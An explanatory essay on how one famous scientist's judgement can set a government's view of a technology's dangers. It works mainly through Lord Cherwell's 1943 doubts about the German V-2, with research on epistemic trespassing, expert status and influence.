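# When a single prominent scientist sets a nation's view of a technology's dangers

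## What it means for one scientist to set a national view

Governments often have to judge the dangers of technologies that few ministers understand, and they have sometimes relied largely on the judgement of one celebrated scientist. On 29 June 1943 the British Defence Committee, with Winston Churchill present, discussed reports that Germany was developing a rocket that could hit London. Duncan Sandys, the junior minister in charge of the inquiry, believed the reports and wanted to bomb Peenemünde, the Baltic research station where agents said the trials were taking place. Lord Cherwell, a physicist who was both a minister and Churchill's scientific adviser, suspected a hoax. According to a chapter of the British official history, *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons*, Cherwell doubted that the Germans would spend effort on anything so unwieldy. He thought the rocket-like objects lying in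 plain view at Peenemünde suggested an elaborate cover plan for some other weapon, possibly a flying bomb. Sandys replied that such a hoax would be absurd, because its most likely result was a heavy raid on a very valuable German station.

Cherwell gave the committee a *dismissal*, which is an expert's public or official judgement that a danger is unreal, impossible or too remote to act on. An *endorsement* is an expert's public or official judgement that a danger is real and calls for action. Both terms refer to a judgement about a particular danger, not to the expert's general tendency to worry. Cherwell dismissed the rocket but suggested that the flying bomb might be genuine.

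People have long worried about this kind of advice. The physicist and novelist C. P. Snow lectured on it at Harvard, and Toulmin (1962), in *Scientist-Overlord*, summarised the complaint that governments make some of their most important decisions in secret, on the advice of scientists whose arguments nobody explains to the electorate. A reviewer in The Spectator (1961) had already raised Snow's question of whether the public must remain "at the mercy of scientific salesmen". People now ask the same question about artificial intelligence, because its best-known researchers disagree in public about whether it could cause a catastrophe.

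### From a reputation to a policy

The process has a rough order:

1. A scientist earns a reputation, usually through work that colleagues in the same field can check.
2. People accept the scientist's word on a new question, often one outside that field.
3. The judgement reaches somebody with the power to decide.
4. The state adopts it. For an endorsement that may mean a law or a budget. For a dismissal it may only mean that nobody prepares.
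5. The influence fades.

Cherwell's career, as Madhusree Mukerjee described it for HistoryNet in 2011, shows how one scientist can gain this kind of influence. Then named Frederick Lindemann, he studied physics in Berlin and helped show that quantum theory applied to solids. During the First World War he worked out how a pilot might recover from a spin, which was almost always fatal at the time, and learned to fly to test the idea himself. Churchill met him in 1921 and was soon asking his opinion on poison gas and anthrax, although his earlier work had little bearing on either. When Churchill took over the Admiralty in 1939, he put Lindemann in charge of S Branch, a small statistical office that filtered scientific and civilian information for him. During the war the two men saw each other almost every day.

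A scheme that Lindemann favoured could be adopted quickly. One of his favourites was to drop mines on parachutes in front of enemy bombers. Factories made some 10,000 of the mines and Churchill ordered a million, but they failed in tests in late 1940, as the scientist Henry Tizard had predicted.

The influence can also fade and come back. Lindemann lost his seat on Tizard's air defence committee in the 1930s after two other members resigned in protest at his behaviour. A few years later he had far more power than Tizard, because Churchill had become prime minister and brought him into government.

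The process can also stop at any point. A famous scientist with no access to ministers may appear often in newspapers for years without changing anything, and a minister can listen to an adviser every week and still not follow the advice.

### Did the scientist move the government?

The link between the advice and the policy is the hardest one to establish. Suppose two countries are each deciding whether to ban a new refrigerator coolant that a few engineers think could explode in a house fire. In the first country, the minister has a draft ban but no firm opinion. She consults a Nobel-winning chemist, who tells her the danger is negligible, and she drops the ban. In the second country, the minister has already promised the manufacturer that there will be no ban. His staff look for a scientist who will call the coolant safe, and after two refuse, they reach the same chemist.

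Both ministers hold a press conference with the chemist beside them and say that they are following the science. A reporter would write the same story about either event. But if the chemist had been ill that month, the first country would probably have banned the coolant, while the second country's minister would have kept phoning other scientists.

Boswell (2008), in *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge*, distinguishes three ways organisations use expertise. In the instrumental use, which is the textbook one, officials want knowledge to improve what they do. In the legitimizing use, they want to look competent to protect their remit and resources. In the substantiating use, they want backing for a position they already hold. Boswell expects the substantiating use where people contest a policy but agree that scientific evidence should settle the matter. Many arguments about dangerous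 technologies meet both conditions.

She also lists signs that distinguish the uses. Officials who want knowledge for its own sake follow the findings closely and do not mind whether anyone notices. Officials who want legitimacy advertise their use of research. Those who want support for a position publicise whatever supports it and take little interest in the details or the methods. In the coolant story, the first minister would have asked the chemist how the tests were done. Boswell studied only one case, the European Commission's directorate for immigration, which she picked because it seemed especially likely to use knowledge symbolically. Her article therefore gives good reason to think these uses exist but little idea of how common they are.

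The question came up again during the coronavirus pandemic, when prime ministers appeared alongside public health experts. A writer for Transforming Society asked whether these experts determined the response or served governments that wanted to legitimise their political choices.

Ministers could remove some of the doubt themselves. The British House of Commons Select Committee on Science and Technology's *First Special Report* records a recommendation that ministers say openly when they base a decision on something other than evidence or scientific advice, including political expediency. In its reply, the government agreed that some decisions properly take account of other factors, and it promised to publish its evidence and reasoning, subject to confidentiality. It also defended letting ministers and officials discuss policy frankly in private. Unfortunately, an outsider would need to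 see those private discussions to tell the two coolant ministers apart.

Without such a record, three questions can still narrow things down. Together they make up the *influence test*:

- Was the government already inclined that way?
- Did others with access say the same?
- Did policy move when the expert's view or access changed?

The reasoning behind the test comes from research on lobbying. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, treats influence as a causal relation between what somebody wanted and what happened. Getting the result one wanted is therefore weak evidence of influence, since it might have happened anyway. *The challenges with measuring the impact of lobbying* describes the overall success rate as a baseline rate plus whatever the lobbying added. In the coolant example, suppose, with made-up numbers, that governments leave seven in ten new coolants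 unrestricted when no famous scientist speaks up, and eight in ten when one calls the coolant safe. The scientist gets the wanted result 80% of the time, but the scientist's word accounts for only ten percentage points of that.

The first two questions help us guess what the policy would have been without the expert. It would probably have been similar if the cabinet had made up its mind before the expert arrived, or if five other advisers were saying the same thing. The third question is closer to an experiment, because the expert's view changes and we can see whether the policy changes too. If the chemist in the coolant story had second thoughts a year later, the first minister would reconsider the policy, while the second would look for another chemist to support it.

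Real cases are less clear-cut. HistoryNet quotes Roy Harrod, an economist who worked in S Branch, on what Cherwell's staff did for Churchill. Most of the time they briefed him against proposals from the rest of the government along "the lines of his own thinking", which sounds like the substantiating use. But when Cherwell disagreed with Churchill, he tried to change his mind, and the "steady drip, drip of the Prof's insistence" usually succeeded. Harrod also thought that the two minds independently "moved alike". If he was right, much of the agreement between Cherwell's advice and Churchill's policy is not evidence of influence. Harrod was Cherwell's friend and subordinate, so his account of Cherwell's persuasiveness deserves some caution. Dür notes that participants have reasons both to overstate influence and to play it down.

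The test also helps with the bombing of German cities. In April 1942 Cherwell sent Churchill a memo arguing that raids on densely populated working-class districts could make a third of the enemy population homeless. Air Chief Marshal Arthur Harris also supported the strategy, and the reviewer in The Spectator agreed with Snow that Cherwell's backing, even with Churchill's support, was not the only reason it prevailed. On the second question, then, Cherwell was partly responsible for Britain's bombing policy, but less so than the memo alone might suggest.

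The third question also has a weakness. An adviser's access often changes because the government changes. Cherwell gained his when Churchill came to office, so a shift in policy in 1940 could reflect the new prime minister as easily as the new adviser.

The test can also miss real influence. Dür warns researchers not to conclude that influence was absent just because they found no proof of it, especially when the persuading happened in private. An actor on the losing side may still have prevented an outcome they would have liked even less, and influence over what officials choose to discuss may not be visible when they make a decision. This last difficulty matters a lot for dismissals, because a fully successful dismissal keeps the danger off the agenda, so no meeting is held and no minutes exist.

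### Why the famous cases mislead

Even if the test worked perfectly, well-known cases would give a distorted picture of how good famous experts are. Historians are more likely to write about a scientist who called a weapon impossible shortly before it arrived than about one who said the same and was right, because in the second case nothing happened afterwards.

R. V. Jones, the physicist who led scientific intelligence at the Air Ministry, had argued against Cherwell at the June meeting. Looking back on the war, he listed four situations that can arise with any new technical development. Walker (1967) quotes the list in *The Mare's Nest by David Irving*, a book review for a CIA journal. If neither side makes the development work, Jones wrote, "this presents no Intelligence problem". He was most interested in the case where his own country's experts fail, or never try, and the enemy succeeds.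 Those priorities are reasonable for an intelligence officer, but they mislead anyone trying to learn how often experts are right, because a correct dismissal usually falls into the category that presents no intelligence problem and so needs no study.

Invented figures show how large the distortion could be. Suppose celebrated scientists dismiss a hundred dangers and are right about ninety of them. Historians then write books about eight of the ten failures and two of the ninety successes. Someone who reads all ten books will find the expert wrong in 80% of them, although the true error rate was 10%. Reading more books of the same kind would not help. Dür similarly criticises case studies of lobbying for favouring the most contentious decisions and those with the most public attention, so that even pooling many such studies will not support a convincing generalisation.

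So the remembered cases cannot show how often famous experts are wrong, but they can show how the process works if the failures are compared with successes. Suppose that in every failure the scientist was speaking outside the field that made them famous. If the same was true in the successes, it could not by itself explain the failures. The comparison should therefore include the chemist Richard Smalley's dismissal of self-replicating molecular machines, which has not been disproved, although somebody may yet build one.

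The relevant cases include warnings as well as dismissals. Albert Einstein warned about the atomic bomb, and the biologist Matthew Meselson warned about biological weapons. A government can rely too heavily on one scientist in either direction, and looking only at dismissals would make excessive trust seem to be a problem of complacency. Warnings bring their own distortion, though, because if a government heeds one and the harm never comes, it can be hard to tell afterwards whether the danger was real.

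### What exactly the expert is judging

Deciding whether a technology is dangerous involves at least three judgements: whether anyone can build it, whether it would do harm, and whether people could control that harm. Each requires different knowledge, so a scientist may be well placed to make one and no better than an informed amateur at the others.

Three days before the June 1943 meeting, Air Scientific Intelligence (1943) had touched on all three in a few lines of an interim report. On building, it said the Germans had struggled to steer the rocket in flight and had probably not entirely solved the problem. On harm, it estimated that production was small, so the rate of bombardment would not be high. On control, the only immediate counter-measure it identified was bombing Peenemünde.

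*The Threat From Long-Range Weapons* shows that different people were working on each of these. Specialists in projectiles and propellants tried to determine how heavy the rocket was and what fuel could lift it. The Ministry of Home Security estimated the harm, starting from a bomb of two and a half tons that had killed eighty people in a London suburb in 1941. One estimate was that rockets with ten-ton warheads, landing on London every hour for thirty days, might in theory kill 108,000 people, though overlapping craters and evacuation would lower the figure considerably. The armed services and civil defence were responsible for control. A senior general had already proposed searching for launching sites from the air and having observer posts watch for ranging shots.

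The judgements also depend on one another. The figure of 108,000 assumed a ten-ton warhead, a weight taken from tentative estimates about a rocket that no British expert had examined. Any mistake about what the Germans could build would also have made the estimated number of deaths wrong.

A dismissal can rest on any of the three. An expert might say that a machine can be built but is harmless, or that it is harmful but easy to contain. The most sweeping dismissal is the *feasibility argument*, which holds that a danger can be ignored because nobody can build the technology behind it. Accepting this argument removes any reason to estimate casualties or plan shelters, so if it is wrong, the people who would have done that work may never have started. Jones thought experts were prone to this mistake, and in the passage Walker quotes, he describes a prejudice "that as we have not done something,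 it is impossible or foolish".

Jones's two adjectives, impossible and foolish, correspond to separate arguments in Cherwell's case in June 1943. The first was that the rocket as then described was hard to reconcile with what British experts thought feasible. The second was that he could not believe the Germans would put so much effort into such a clumsy weapon. This second argument was a guess about how Hitler's government would choose to spend its money, and a physicist had no special qualification to make it.

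## How standing in one field becomes authority in another

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2018) uses the title phrase to mean judging questions outside one's expertise. Cherwell's guess about German spending would count as an example. Ballantyne's clearest example is the chemist Linus Pauling, who won one Nobel Prize for chemistry and another for campaigning against atomic weapons. Pauling later announced that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. Medical researchers ran studies, found no such benefits and dismissed him as a crackpot, and he accused them of fraud. Companies that made vitamin C tablets funded his campaign.

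Pauling's first Nobel Prize was good evidence that he was a good chemist. It is less obvious why people took it as evidence for his claims about colds, and whether they were foolish to do so.

### What a trespasser lacks

Ballantyne defines a field by a set of questions, which can be very narrow, so his fields need not match university departments. People are experts in a field only if they have enough evidence to answer its questions reliably and enough skill to interpret that evidence. Newton was an expert on the physics of his day even though many of his views were mistaken. Disciplines contain subfields with their own methods and evidence, and a scientist has to earn competence in each one separately, so a professor can trespass on another field while staying within their own discipline.

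Some questions also belong to several fields at once. Ballantyne calls them hybridized, and one of his examples is what caused the extinction at the end of the Cretaceous period, which palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers study with different tools. Most questions about dangerous technologies are like this. In the refrigerator example, the Nobel-winning chemist may know only the chemistry, but deciding whether to ban the coolant also takes knowledge of how refrigerators leak, how house fires spread and whether owners read warning labels.

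Ballantyne thinks a scientist who knows that a question is hybridized should become less confident, and should usually either learn the other field or retreat to a narrower question. He gives the example of a mechanic who has two tests for an engine fault, one that takes five minutes and one that takes several hours. If the quick test is reliable, the mechanic can skip the slow one. The scientist has less reason to rely on one field's test, because knowing that the question is hybridized is itself a reason to doubt that the test is enough.

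An expert can also give a conditional answer. The chemist could tell the minister that the gas cannot ignite if a leak never fills more than a certain share of the kitchen's air, and leave someone else to find out how fast refrigerators leak. That answer would be useful, though less interesting to the press.

Ballantyne considers three ways trespassers can defend themselves. One is to argue that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, which is how he justifies ignoring astrologers, though he warns that researchers are often too quick to call another field worthless. Another is to argue that evidence from their own field settles the matter, but then they need to explain why everyone else is still arguing about it.

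A physicist may claim authority over the question of a technology's dangers by arguing that the technology is not feasible. Physics does rule out some machines, such as perpetual motion machines, and a government can ignore their dangers without consulting experts in other fields. But the argument is conclusive only if it rules out every possible design, including those the physicist has never thought of. An expert who has ruled out every design they know of can easily believe they have ruled out every possible one.

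The remaining defence is that skills transfer from one field to another. The biologist Richard Dawkins has suggested he cannot see what expertise philosophers of religion could have that scientists like him lack. Psychologists have studied transfer for more than a century, and Ballantyne finds their results discouraging. In a 1941 experiment, schoolboys in Ohio fired BB guns at an underwater target. Boys who had heard an explanation of refraction adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the target's depth. Transfer was easy in this case because the new task closely resembled the old one. In another study, Brazilian children who could do sums while selling corn and peanuts in the street could not do similar sums with pencil and paper at school.

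People also apply skills to problems that those skills cannot solve. When researchers asked middle-school students how old a ship's captain was if the ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, about three quarters of the students gave a number.

Most of these subjects were children, and a Nobel laureate might do better. Ballantyne also describes an experiment in which professional historians and high-school seniors interpreted conflicting documents about a battle in the American Revolution. Specialists in American history did best, other historians somewhat worse, and the students worst. So expertise seems to help in nearby fields, but less than in one's own. On that evidence, a physicist should be better than most people at judging a rocket's fuel, but not much better at judging Hitler's budget. Even a scientist whose skills transferred perfectly would lack the other field's evidence.

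Ballantyne suggests asking experts who make claims outside their field for a track record in the new one, as one would ask a classical pianist who claims to play bebop to play some. This is reasonable advice for claims about vitamin C, but it is harder to follow when a technology is so new that nobody has a track record.

### When outsiders help

In Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the economics writer Noah Smith objects that Ballantyne never settles who decides who is trespassing. Communities of experts mostly certify one another, and Smith thinks a group can occupy a subject without having the expertise it claims, which he calls "epistemic squatting". One of his examples is the "freshwater" school of macroeconomists, whose members won Nobel Prizes and, in his view, gave very bad advice during and after the financial crisis. Other economists had been debunking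 the school's models for years, but he thinks it stayed dominant until critics took the argument to the public.

Smith also thinks Ballantyne ignores the benefits of outsiders, who bring new ideas, make incumbents work harder, and feel less pressure to agree with everybody else. He cites a study that recruited hundreds of roofers, carpenters and inline skaters to work on the problem of uncomfortable safety gear. Each group was better at thinking of novel solutions for the other groups' fields than for its own. He also cites the journalist Zeynep Tufekci as an example of resisting consensus. She argued early in the coronavirus pandemic that masks were useful, against the guidance of American and international health authorities. He admits that the pandemic also produced many cranks.

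The safety-gear study is good evidence that outsiders make useful suggestions, but someone still has to test the new gear before anyone relies on it. A suggestion that is dismissed may never be tested. Ballantyne accepts that people can investigate questions outside their field and objects only to their holding confident opinions, so he and Smith disagree less than they seem to. Tufekci is the harder case for him because she reached a confident verdict and, according to Smith, the experts later admitted that she was right. Neither writer counts cases, so it remains unclear whether a confident outsider is more likely to be right, like Tufekci, or wrong, like Pauling.

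Fields also overlap more than the word "trespassing" suggests, so what matters is whether a person's knowledge covers the specific question. A blood specialist in charge of a patient might overrule a cancer specialist who recommends a bone marrow transplant, because the patient cannot absorb enough food to qualify for one. A hospital's lawyer can reasonably explain how the rules define brain death, but should not advise on ventilator settings.

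In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley accept that outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised. But they argue that an outsider must also know how and to whom to defer, which means taking existing opinions and the shape of the debate very seriously and being cautious about dissent. They think this is mostly know-how that comes from long experience in a field, and that trespassers almost always lack it. Pauling is a good example. He could presumably read a medical study, but he treated the people who disagreed with him as frauds.

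Ballantyne's remedy is for scientists who work outside their own field to do so with colleagues from the other field. If such a colleague tests a scientist's answer and thinks it sounds right, the scientist has better reason to believe it. A government could easily apply this by asking its famous adviser which specialists had looked at the advice and what they had objected to.

### Learning to talk like an insider

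The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans treat the same problem more as a matter of degree, asking how much of the new field someone has learned and distinguishing several kinds of expertise.

*Contributory expertise* is the ability to do the work of a field, and it does not require a degree. After fallout from Chernobyl landed on the hills of Cumbria, in northern England, scientists treated the problem as one of radioactive isotopes, soils and vegetation. They overlooked the local farmers, who knew how to manage sheep on those hills. In *Expertise revisited II*, Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016) count this as a technical mistake because the farmers had expertise the problem required.

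*Interactional expertise* is the ability to discuss a field's work as its practitioners do, without being able to do it. Collins acquired some by spending years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves. In 2000 he had a heated argument with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, which was building four-kilometre detectors. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) reproduces part of the argument. Collins, borrowing the objections of a disaffected LIGO scientist, argued that work on a 40-metre prototype had not taught the physicists enough about noise to build the big machines with confidence. Barish replied that it had, and that the remaining work was engineering.

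A sociologist was able to press a technical objection on the head of a large physics project. LIGO did eventually detect gravitational waves. Collins and colleagues accept that people with only interactional expertise often should not have the power to make such decisions.

*Referred expertise* is expertise from one field applied indirectly in another. *Trading Zones Revisited* (2017) gives the example of astrophysicists who brought their knowledge to the gravitational-wave community. They fitted in because they had learned to talk gravitational-wave physics. Collins and colleagues now hold that technical referred expertise works only if the person has at least interactional expertise in the new field. By that standard, Pauling's standing in chemistry would not have been enough. This suggests asking whether any celebrated adviser has spent enough time with the people working on the technology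 to argue with them on their own terms.

Collins and colleagues also describe referred discrimination, the skill of judging scientists rather than their science. Managers who have dealt with researchers in one field know that the champions of an approach tend to say it is simple and ready to use, and that everyone else's ideas will not work. They can then discount similar claims in another field. Eminent scientists who have run large projects probably have a lot of this skill. It should help them spot exaggerated promises, but it could also mislead them about dangers, because a warning that a technology will be powerful enough to do great harm can sound a lot like an enthusiast's promise that it will work.

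### What a famous name does

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans (2002) write that in the 1950s and 1960s, social scientists and the public thought a good scientific training entitled people to speak decisively in their own field, and often in other fields too. Cherwell's career fell in roughly the same period.

Fame adds to this authority. In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton wrote that "eminent scientists get disproportionately great credit" for their contributions, while unknown scientists get too little for comparable work. He called this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about those who have much receiving more. Merton usually gets credit for the term, although *Pandora's Box* attributes it jointly to him and the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman.

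*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect of an author's standing on peer review, using a real submission to a finance journal. Vernon Smith, who won the economics Nobel in 2002, had written a paper with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. Smith's work had been cited about 54,000 times and Inoua's 42 times. Nobody had posted or presented the paper, so reviewers could not look up who wrote it. The journal's editor invited 3,299 researchers to review it, and 534 sent in reports. Smith and Inoua also co-wrote *Nobel and novice*.

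The cleanest comparison uses the 313 reports from people whose invitation named no author. They received a manuscript with Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name only after they had agreed to review it. Leaving names out of the invitation matters because a name affects who agrees. Among people who answered, 38.5% accepted an invitation that named Smith, while 28.5% accepted one that named Inoua.

| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
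|---|---|---|---|
| Vernon Smith | 102 | 22.6% | 58.8% |
| None | 110 | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Sabiou Inoua | 101 | 65.4% | 9.9% |

Smith's name cut rejections by more than half compared with no name. Reviewers who saw it also rated the same text higher for novelty and for how well the data supported its conclusions. They had little to gain from flattery, because the authors would never learn who had reviewed the paper. Huber and colleagues think the reviewers assumed that a prominent researcher's paper was good.

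These reviewers were researchers who had the whole argument in front of them. A minister often has only the conclusion and the name, so the name may count for even more. The experiment cannot confirm this, because it used one paper and one laureate, and Smith was writing in his own discipline, so he is a poor stand-in for Pauling. A closer test would give doctors a paper on cancer and tell some of them that a famous chemist wrote it.

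Ballantyne and Dunning's *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf* describes a survey about subjects such as vaccines, climate change and nuclear power. People who understood how the scientific method limits what scientists can claim trusted scientific conclusions more, while those who did not tended to believe that scientists could say whatever they liked. Trust based on the method is reasonable, but it ought to weaken when scientists talk about subjects to which they have not applied the method themselves. The survey did not test whether people notice when scientists do this.

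### Whether reputation predicts accuracy

Relying on reputation would still make sense if well-regarded experts were usually more accurate. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested this with 123 experts in fields such as medicine, ecology and biosecurity, at six workshops in Australia and New Zealand. The participants briefly described their training and experience to one another, then privately rated everyone, including themselves, from 0 to 10 on how well they expected each person to answer questions about the workshop's topic. Each person's status was measured as the average rating they received from the others.

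The participants then answered five to ten factual questions in their own area. The researchers could check the answers against sources such as regulatory databases and unpublished experimental results. For each quantity, participants gave the lowest and highest realistic values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lay within the range. They looked at one another's estimates, discussed them in most cases, and answered again privately. The researchers scored the best guesses on a logarithmic scale, so a guess ten times too high counted the same as one ten times too low.

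Workshop participants agreed closely about who the experts were. The correlation between how they rated themselves and how others rated them ranged from 0.68 to 0.94 across the workshops (1 is perfect agreement). Some groups reached this agreement after introductions that lasted about a minute.

Their agreement was a poor predictor of who got the answers right. The correlation between status and accuracy ranged from −0.22 to 0.39 in the first round and from −0.12 to 0.47 in the second, where a positive value means higher-status people were more accurate. None of these correlations was statistically significant.

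Status may still be a weak guide to accuracy. The groups had only 13 to 25 people, so a correlation had to reach roughly 0.4 to 0.55 to count as significant, and nine of the twelve results leaned towards higher-status people being more accurate. The six second-round correlations average about 0.2 in the same direction. If that were the true figure, status would account for less than 5% of the differences in accuracy. That would be a slight reason to prefer a well-regarded adviser to an obscure one, but far too little to justify listening to that adviser alone.

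After discussion, the group averages generally did at least as well as the best-regarded person in the group. This is one argument for *structured elicitation*, in which officials collect separate numerical judgements from several experts under fixed rules and combine them.

Burgman's experts answered questions about facts that somebody already knew, and new dangers are probably harder to judge. Burgman and colleagues point out that experience improves judgement when feedback is quick and clear, as it is for weather forecasters, who can check a forecast within days. A physicist who calls a weapon impossible may wait twenty years to find out whether that was right. If the weapon never appears, the physicist may not learn whether it was impossible or nobody tried very hard to build it.

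### Choosing whom to believe

None of these studies tested how ministers respond to a famous adviser. Ministers might be more easily impressed than Huber's reviewers, because they understand less of the argument, or more suspicious, because people with impressive titles lobby them all the time. They are certainly under more time pressure. As Collins and Evans note, politics moves faster than scientific agreement, so politicians have to decide who counts as an expert before anyone can know who was right.

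Hearing from several experts helps, but a minister then has to choose between them. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* compares this choice to trespassing. A minister may distrust a scientist who takes industry money, for example, but also lacks the expertise to judge whether a rival's interests are less compromising. The question may itself cross fields. The same article points out that someone who can assess how viruses evolve typically cannot judge whether the benefits of a lockdown outweigh its harms.

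Governments sometimes pick advisers from outside the field. President Trump took advice on COVID-19 from Scott Atlas, a neuroradiologist. *How Did CNBSS Influence Guidelines for So Long*, an article about breast cancer screening, treats this as epistemic trespassing and criticizes Canada on similar grounds. Kidney specialists chaired the Canadian panel on breast screening guidelines in both 2011 and 2018, and the teams included no radiologist, oncologist or breast surgeon.

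The complaint has some merit, but a government can have good reason to appoint outsiders. Radiologists carry out the screening, so a panel of radiologists would have had a stake in the answer. A government may not find one person who is both competent and independent.

None of this bothers a minister who has already decided, like the second minister in the coolant story. He could have used a Nobel Prize in chemistry just as well to support a position on vitamin C.

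## Two rocket dismissals: Cherwell in Britain and Bush in the United States

One of Cherwell's reasons for doubting the German rocket in June 1943 was that it did not fit what British experts thought anyone could build. Historians now know what the real rocket, the V-2, weighed and what fuel it burned, so they can check his argument with some arithmetic. The argument was fairly good, but it applied to a different rocket from the one the Germans were building.

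### A rocket full of cordite

The rockets British experts knew best burned cordite, a solid propellant. According to *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons*, most experts who looked at the problem assumed the Germans were using it too. Britain had paid very little attention to liquid fuels.

An early estimate, from April 1943, put the rocket at 95 feet long and nine and a half tons, with a warhead of one and a quarter tons and a launcher about a hundred yards long. These figures seem to have depended on solid fuel, though nobody wrote that down. The length and the launcher were wrong, but the weights were roughly right. The V-2 weighed nearly thirteen tons, and its warhead weighed just under one ton.

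The estimates then got worse. By mid-May Sandys was reporting, with reservations, that the rocket might weigh seventy tons and carry a warhead of up to ten tons. In June, reconnaissance aircraft photographed objects at Peenemünde that looked about 38 feet long and seven feet across, which seemed consistent with a weight of sixty to a hundred tons.

Somebody thinking of cordite could plausibly reach such a figure. A cylinder of that size holds about 41 cubic metres. If solid propellant weighs 1.6 tonnes per cubic metre, filling the cylinder would take about 66 tonnes, not counting the steel. This is only a rough guide, because a real rocket tapers and carries other things besides fuel.

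One prisoner of war had correctly told interrogators that the fuel was alcohol. But another thought the rocket might weigh sixty tons, and the British had no good reason to believe one over the other.

### Why the casing matters

A rocket moves by throwing exhaust backwards. At the start, each ton of exhaust has to push a nearly full rocket, while near the end it pushes a nearly empty one, so the last tons of fuel add much more speed than the first. Adding up all these pushes gives the rocket equation:

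final speed = exhaust speed × ln(weight at launch ÷ weight once the fuel is gone)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The equation uses the ratio of the rocket's full weight to its empty weight, not the rocket's size.

The V-2 burned about four tons of alcohol and five of liquid oxygen, so if it weighed thirteen tons at launch, it weighed four when the fuel ran out. We can compare it with an imaginary thirteen-ton rocket with a one-ton warhead and a steel casing as heavy as its cordite fuel. We assume that the exhaust leaves both rockets at two kilometres per second, which is about right for the V-2 and probably generous for the cordite of the time. We also assume that neither rocket loses speed to air resistance or gravity while burning fuel, and that both then coast like a shell fired at 45 degrees over flat ground. Each rocket's range is then the square of its speed when the fuel runs out,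 divided by the acceleration due to gravity.

| | V-2 | Rocket with a heavy casing |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel | 9 tons | 6 tons |
| Everything else | 4 tons | 7 tons |
| Full weight ÷ empty weight | 3.25 | 1.86 |
| Ideal final speed | 5,300 mph | 2,800 mph |
| Ideal range | 350 miles | 97 miles |

Real rockets fall short of their ideal speed. The V-2 reached roughly 3,300 miles an hour and flew about 120 miles on its first fully successful trial, in October 1942. If the heavy rocket lost the same share of its ideal speed as the V-2 did, it would travel less than forty miles and could not reach London from France.

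A bigger rocket would not go much farther. As long as the casing weighs as much as the fuel, the full weight is less than twice the empty weight, which limits the ideal range to about 120 miles at any size, even without a warhead. Someone who assumed a steel casing was therefore right to find the story incredible, unless the Germans had a much better fuel or were stacking one rocket on top of another.

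The V-2 avoided this limit because it did not need a heavy casing. Solid fuel burns inside its casing, so the whole casing has to withstand the pressure. The V-2 pumped liquid propellants from light tanks into a small combustion chamber, and only the chamber had to be that strong.

The principles of liquid-fuelled rockets were already public. The American Robert Goddard proposed hydrogen and oxygen as rocket fuels in 1919 and launched a rocket fuelled by petrol and liquid oxygen in 1926. Hermann Oberth published a treatise in German on liquid-fuelled space rockets in 1923.

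Colonel Becker, who was responsible for the German army's rocket research, also had doubts. He reported in January 1932 that black powder was the only practical propellant for the moment. But Walter Dornberger, an artillery officer under him, persuaded him to let work on liquid fuels continue, and that year Dornberger assigned three technicians and five mechanics to it. Becker was probably right at the time, and the army paid for the small team to find out whether liquid fuels would become practical.

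Other feasibility arguments have lasted longer, including Smalley's against self-replicating machines.

### The beams and the petrol coupons

R. V. Jones had already seen an expert dismiss an intelligence finding as technically impossible. In a 1947 lecture that appears in the CIA's *Scientific Intelligence*, he said he had concluded in June 1940 that German bombers would follow radio beams to their targets at night. An authority on radio waves said this was impossible because such a beam could not bend far enough round the Earth to reach a bomber over England. His opinion nearly stopped a planned flight to look for the beams. Churchill ordered the flight to go ahead, and the crew found the beams where Jones had expected. Jones gave Cherwell some credit for the quick response, so Cherwell did not always side with experts against intelligence reports.

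Jones noticed that British experts were repeatedly wrong about new German weapons, although they were usually better than the Germans in their own fields. He came to think of such an expert, who "spies on the laws of nature", as one more source, like an agent or a photograph. If the expert disagreed with the other sources, Jones thought it worth going over all the evidence again, including the expert's, but without giving the expert the final word.

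Sandys argued that the rocket was unlikely to be a hoax, because a hoax would get a valuable German station bombed. His argument worked only if Peenemünde really was valuable, and one of the most useful pieces of evidence for that was a circular Jones had about how to apply for petrol coupons. A clerk in the German Air Ministry had addressed it to the air force's experimental stations, apparently in order of importance, and Peenemünde came above some that the British already knew were important. The clerk could hardly have expected Jones to read the circular, so it was unlikely to have been written to mislead him.

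At the meeting on 29 June, Churchill asked Jones for his opinion. Jones told the committee that Peenemünde was one of Germany's two most important experimental stations and that the case for the rocket was rather stronger than his case for the beams had been. He would not say when the Germans might be ready to use the rocket. The committee decided to bomb Peenemünde.

Jones was not much better than anyone else at guessing the rocket's weight. In the lecture he contrasted the rocket experts' estimate of 80 tons with his own section's prediction of 12. But his section must have made that prediction later, because its report of 26 June 1943, in German History in Documents and Images' *Miracle Weapons* (1943), gave a weight of 40 to 80 tons. The same report called the evidence for the rocket "beyond doubt of 'planting'". Jones could be that confident because he was not inferring the rocket's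 existence from its design.

Bomber Command attacked on the night of 17 August with 597 aircraft, and 40 did not return. The raid killed 735 people. Jones believed that it burned the production drawings just as they were ready to go to industry, and that it delayed the rocket by several months. The Germans moved production underground and most of the test launches to Poland. But the rocket also had serious faults of its own. Of 57 attempted launches in Poland by mid-March 1944, only 26 rockets left the ground and four reached the target area. It is therefore hard to say how much of the delay the bombing caused.

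### Cherwell loses the argument

In the late summer of 1943 Isaac Lubbock, a fuel expert from an oil company, visited the United States and saw how American engineers used a pump to feed liquid fuel to a rocket. British designs had used heavy bottles of compressed air instead. Within days of returning, he sketched a liquid-fuelled rocket the size of the objects in the photographs. Ten of the eleven scientists and technicians on a committee then agreed that such a rocket could carry one to five tons for 200 miles.

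The eleventh was Alwyn Crow, who directed Britain's work on projectiles. Ballantyne's advice to consult a colleague from the relevant field might not have helped Cherwell, because Crow was the obvious person to consult. The British specialists were experts in solid-fuel rockets, but the missing knowledge belonged to a different subfield.

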